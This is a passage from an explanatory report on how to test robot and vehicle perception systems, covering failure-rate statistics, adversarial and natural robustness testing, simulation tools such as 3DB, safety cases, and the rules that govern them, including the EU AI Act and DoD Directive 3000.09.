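The formula for error under attack is too strict to be a practical target, because almost anything that perceives, including a person, can be fooled somehow. A more useful question is how much effort an attacker needs to fool the robot.

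### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a robot passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.)

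| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Errors if the robot passes 1,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every three years |

At one minute each, 3 million trials would take nearly six years without a break. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, they need 300 new trials without a failure to bring the limit back down to 1%, because they have adjusted the system to the old ones.

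The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred frames from a ten-second video are closer to one trial than to 300. If a team photographs ten walls 30 times each, and results for the same wall have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 300 pictures then count as about 19 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 14%. For the same reason, the earlier limit of 1 in 850 for GhostBusters' errors on real signs is probably too low.

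Finally, the limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If the delivery robot's 300 trials are spread at random over a year, about three of them take place in fog. A robot that fails 20% of the time in fog has a 51% chance of passing all three. It would take 300 trials in fog to show that the robot fails there less than 1% of the time. Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as fog, darkness and a dirty lens, make 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take about 307,000 trials. Experience on the road has the same weakness, since few of the Uber cars' many trips along the Tempe route can have involved someone wheeling a bicycle across it.

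### When someone is looking for the failure

Suppose that one stimulus in 1,000 fools the robot, where a stimulus is any object, picture or movement that someone might put in front of it. A test with 300 random stimuli has only a 26% chance of including at least one that fools it. A robot that meets few strange stimuli may run for years without a mistake.

If a robot fails on one in 1,000 random stimuli, someone who can keep trying them needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works. Half of all attackers would succeed within about 700 attempts, and 95% within 3,000. If the trick is repeatable, the attacker can then reuse that stimulus, and the robot's failure rate against them rises to close to 100%. The stimulus will probably also work on every other robot with the same software.

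Making perception errors rarer can protect a robot from accidents more than from attackers. If engineers reduce the share of stimuli that fool the robot from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, accidental failures become ten times rarer. An attacker needs ten times as many attempts, but at one per second on a simulated copy of the robot, those take under three hours instead of 17 minutes.

An attacker who can see the system's confidence score can keep each small change that lowers it, which is usually much faster than guessing at random. Attacks developed on a copy may not work on the real robot, though. Only one of the umbrella patterns that Xie and colleagues designed on research trackers worked on commercial drones. An attacker who has to practise on the real robot in public is also easier to stop, because an operator who investigates the fifth unexplained stop at a street corner will probably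 catch them long before they have made a thousand attempts.

For a test of adversarial robustness to be useful, the testers have to state what the attackers knew, what they were allowed to change and how many attempts they had. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a test, because the next attacker may try something completely different. If testers fail to fool a robot in 3,000 attempts, they have shown only that their methods didn't work with that amount of effort.

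Mathematical proof can sometimes replace trials. For a given picture, verification software may be able to prove that no haze up to a set density changes the label. The proof covers every density in that range, which no number of trials can do. But it holds only for that picture and that formula for haze, and it takes far more computing than a test. This method also can't cover everything a prankster might put on a car's bonnet, because nobody has a formula for that.

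### Adding haze and blur to pictures

Natural robustness is easier to test, because engineers can list many of the conditions in advance. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University degraded pictures containing people in various ways and compared what several leading person detectors found before and after (*Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, 2018). The people stay in the same place in each picture, so nobody has to label the pictures again.

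Realistic haze requires knowing how far away things are. The usual formula for the brightness of a pixel is

*I* = *J* e^(−*βd*) + *A*(1 − e^(−*βd*)),

where *J* is its brightness on a clear day, *A* the brightness of the haze, *d* the distance and *β* the density. With a density of 0.03 per metre, a person 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast, and a person 50 metres away keeps 22%. A filter that ignores distance would fade them equally. The researchers therefore used pairs of pictures from stereo cameras, which provide distances, to simulate haze and poor focus.

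In some cases performance collapsed after changes that people could barely see. Pezzementi and colleagues show the pictures in which moderate blur or haze most affected a detector called MS-CNN. Its score for the person fell so far that an operator would have had to accept between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false positives per picture to keep detecting that person. An operator who previously accepted one false positive in 10,000 pictures, for example, would then have to accept between one in ten pictures and ten in every picture. These are the worst cases, and the detectors are now old.

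The researchers also found that simpler effects, which ignore distance, could sometimes predict how a detector would perform under the realistic ones. Teams without stereo pictures can therefore still look for obvious weaknesses. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* describes a current open-source tool of this kind. The tool does not simulate full atmospheric physics and is meant for early screening before more demanding tests.

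Tests on separate pictures can't find every fault. The lost tracking history in Tempe, for example, would show up only in a sequence of frames. But missing a person in one blurred frame may do no harm if the tracker keeps following them into the next. Engineers also have to test the whole system in moving scenes, where its own actions affect what it sees next.

### Searching for failures in simulation

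*3DB*, the simulator Leclerc and colleagues used to put animal skins on household objects, can vary much more than image quality. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings and chooses what to vary, such as pose, background, lighting or distance. The software then renders the scenes, runs the vision model on each and sorts the failures.

Testing one object in every combination of 408 backgrounds, 50 poses, ten distances and ten kinds of lighting would take about 2 million pictures. 3DB therefore lets users decide how to search the combinations instead of rendering them all.

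Leclerc and colleagues tested the image classifier ResNet-18 on 16 kinds of object. Its average accuracy in front of a grey pier was a fifth of its accuracy in front of a factory yard. They then put a coffee mug in front of all 408 of the study's backgrounds. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains, even though mugs are rare there, and worst indoors and in cities. Clutter explains this better than context does, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose.

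Some failures appeared only when conditions were combined. The classifier was good at recognising an orange at double size, but not when the enlarged orange was in front of one particular sunlit mountain landscape. Testing size and background separately would have missed this failure.

The simulator can also help show why a model fails. The classifier did worse on the mug when the inside was visible, and the researchers suspected this was because mugs in the training pictures usually contain coffee. They rendered the mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same across all the mixtures from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. One person went from the idea to this result in less than a day.

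A failure in simulation matters only if it also happens in reality. To check this, the researchers chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They rebuilt the scenes in a studio, using a phone app to line up each object, and photographed them. The classifier's results on the photograph and the rendering matched in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because their surfaces are harder to simulate.

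This is good evidence that most of the failures are real, at least for single objects in one room. But a 15% mismatch is too high to rely on simulated successes alone where safety is at stake. Part of the problem with the mugs may lie in the 3D model, because even in an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognised only 13.4% of the rendered mugs, compared with 42% of the mugs in ImageNet photographs. 3DB can also vary only what its user thought to include, so it would not have produced a somersaulting Marine unless somebody had asked for one.

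### What a safety case adds

Test results alone don't show whether a robot is safe enough, because safety also depends on what happens after a mistake. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Suppose the makers of the yard robot from the first section claim that it will not injure anyone. Their tests show that the camera misses at most 1% of people. The robot also has a bumper that stops it on contact, at a speed too low to hurt an adult, and the bumper fails at most 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen in at most one encounter in 10,000. The makers have to state and defend that assumption. This is fairly easy here because the bumper works the same way whatever the camera sees, so it would protect even a child inside a cardboard box.

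The safety case also has to address conditions the tests left out. If nobody tested the robot in fog, its makers can promise that it will stop when fog comes in, but they need evidence that it can recognise fog, which is also a perception task.

After the robot goes into service, its operators can check whether the claims in its safety case still hold. If the safety case assumes one unexplained stop per 100 hours and the robot averages three, something in the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. An increase could also mean that someone is experimenting on the robot.

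The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers want it to succeed and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. A hazard that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the argument. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, therefore calls for an independent assessment of the safety case as well as the case itself. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

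### What the rules require

The other main rules are ISO 21448 (a voluntary standard for road vehicles), two EU laws, and the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). None of them specifies an acceptable failure rate. They differ most in how they treat deliberate deception.

| Rule | What it covers | Foreseeable conditions | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
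| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Yes, including foreseeable misuse | No |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Yes | Partly: requires a security plan but leaves the methods to other standards |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including many industrial robots | Yes | Yes, if malicious attempts are reasonably foreseeable |
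| Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, with decoys and spoofing named |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part is working as designed, for example when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Most of the mistakes in this report are of this kind, and older safety standards don't deal with them well because they concentrate on faults. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which can separate similar mistakes oddly. When the Mobileye device read lottery numbers as speed limits, the standard would cover the hazard that the lottery company created by accident, but probably not the one that researchers created by altering a number on purpose.

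Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The systems must also resist attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). These inputs could include a projected image of a pedestrian as well as a computed pattern, although engineers often reserve the article's term for them, "adversarial examples", for computed inputs.

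These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some policing and critical infrastructure systems, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*.

Many robots will not come under Article 15 directly even then. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the industry's own safety law takes precedence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in practice, machinery no longer has to meet the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Cars were already in that part of the annex, and the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. For a factory arm, the relevant law is now the Machinery Regulation, which requires control systems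 to withstand outside influences, including malicious attempts by third parties that the maker could reasonably foresee. Misleading signs have featured in published experiments for years, so a maker would find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable.

### Weapons and adaptive enemies

Directive 3000.09 is the most explicit about deception. It requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure lists decoys, jamming and spoofing alongside software errors. Testers must also confirm that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed quickly with new data, which matters if the enemy repaints its trucks every two months. An approved autonomous weapon may need a new review by senior officials if it later changes so much that the expected countermeasures are substantially different.

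The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but doesn't define them. Paul Scharre (2023) points out that its 2012 predecessor required tests to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, which is a stronger demand than the current standard of sufficient confidence. Supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against sudden missile attacks need testing but not the senior review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases.

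The Pentagon may not always follow its own rules on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey concerned guidelines separate from the directive, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive also calls for monitoring, because a weapon that passed its tests may meet conditions or countermeasures that the tests did not include.

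The 2023 directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary raising concerns about a rapid update and asking how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write some of the directive's tests for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the department could not drop them on its own.
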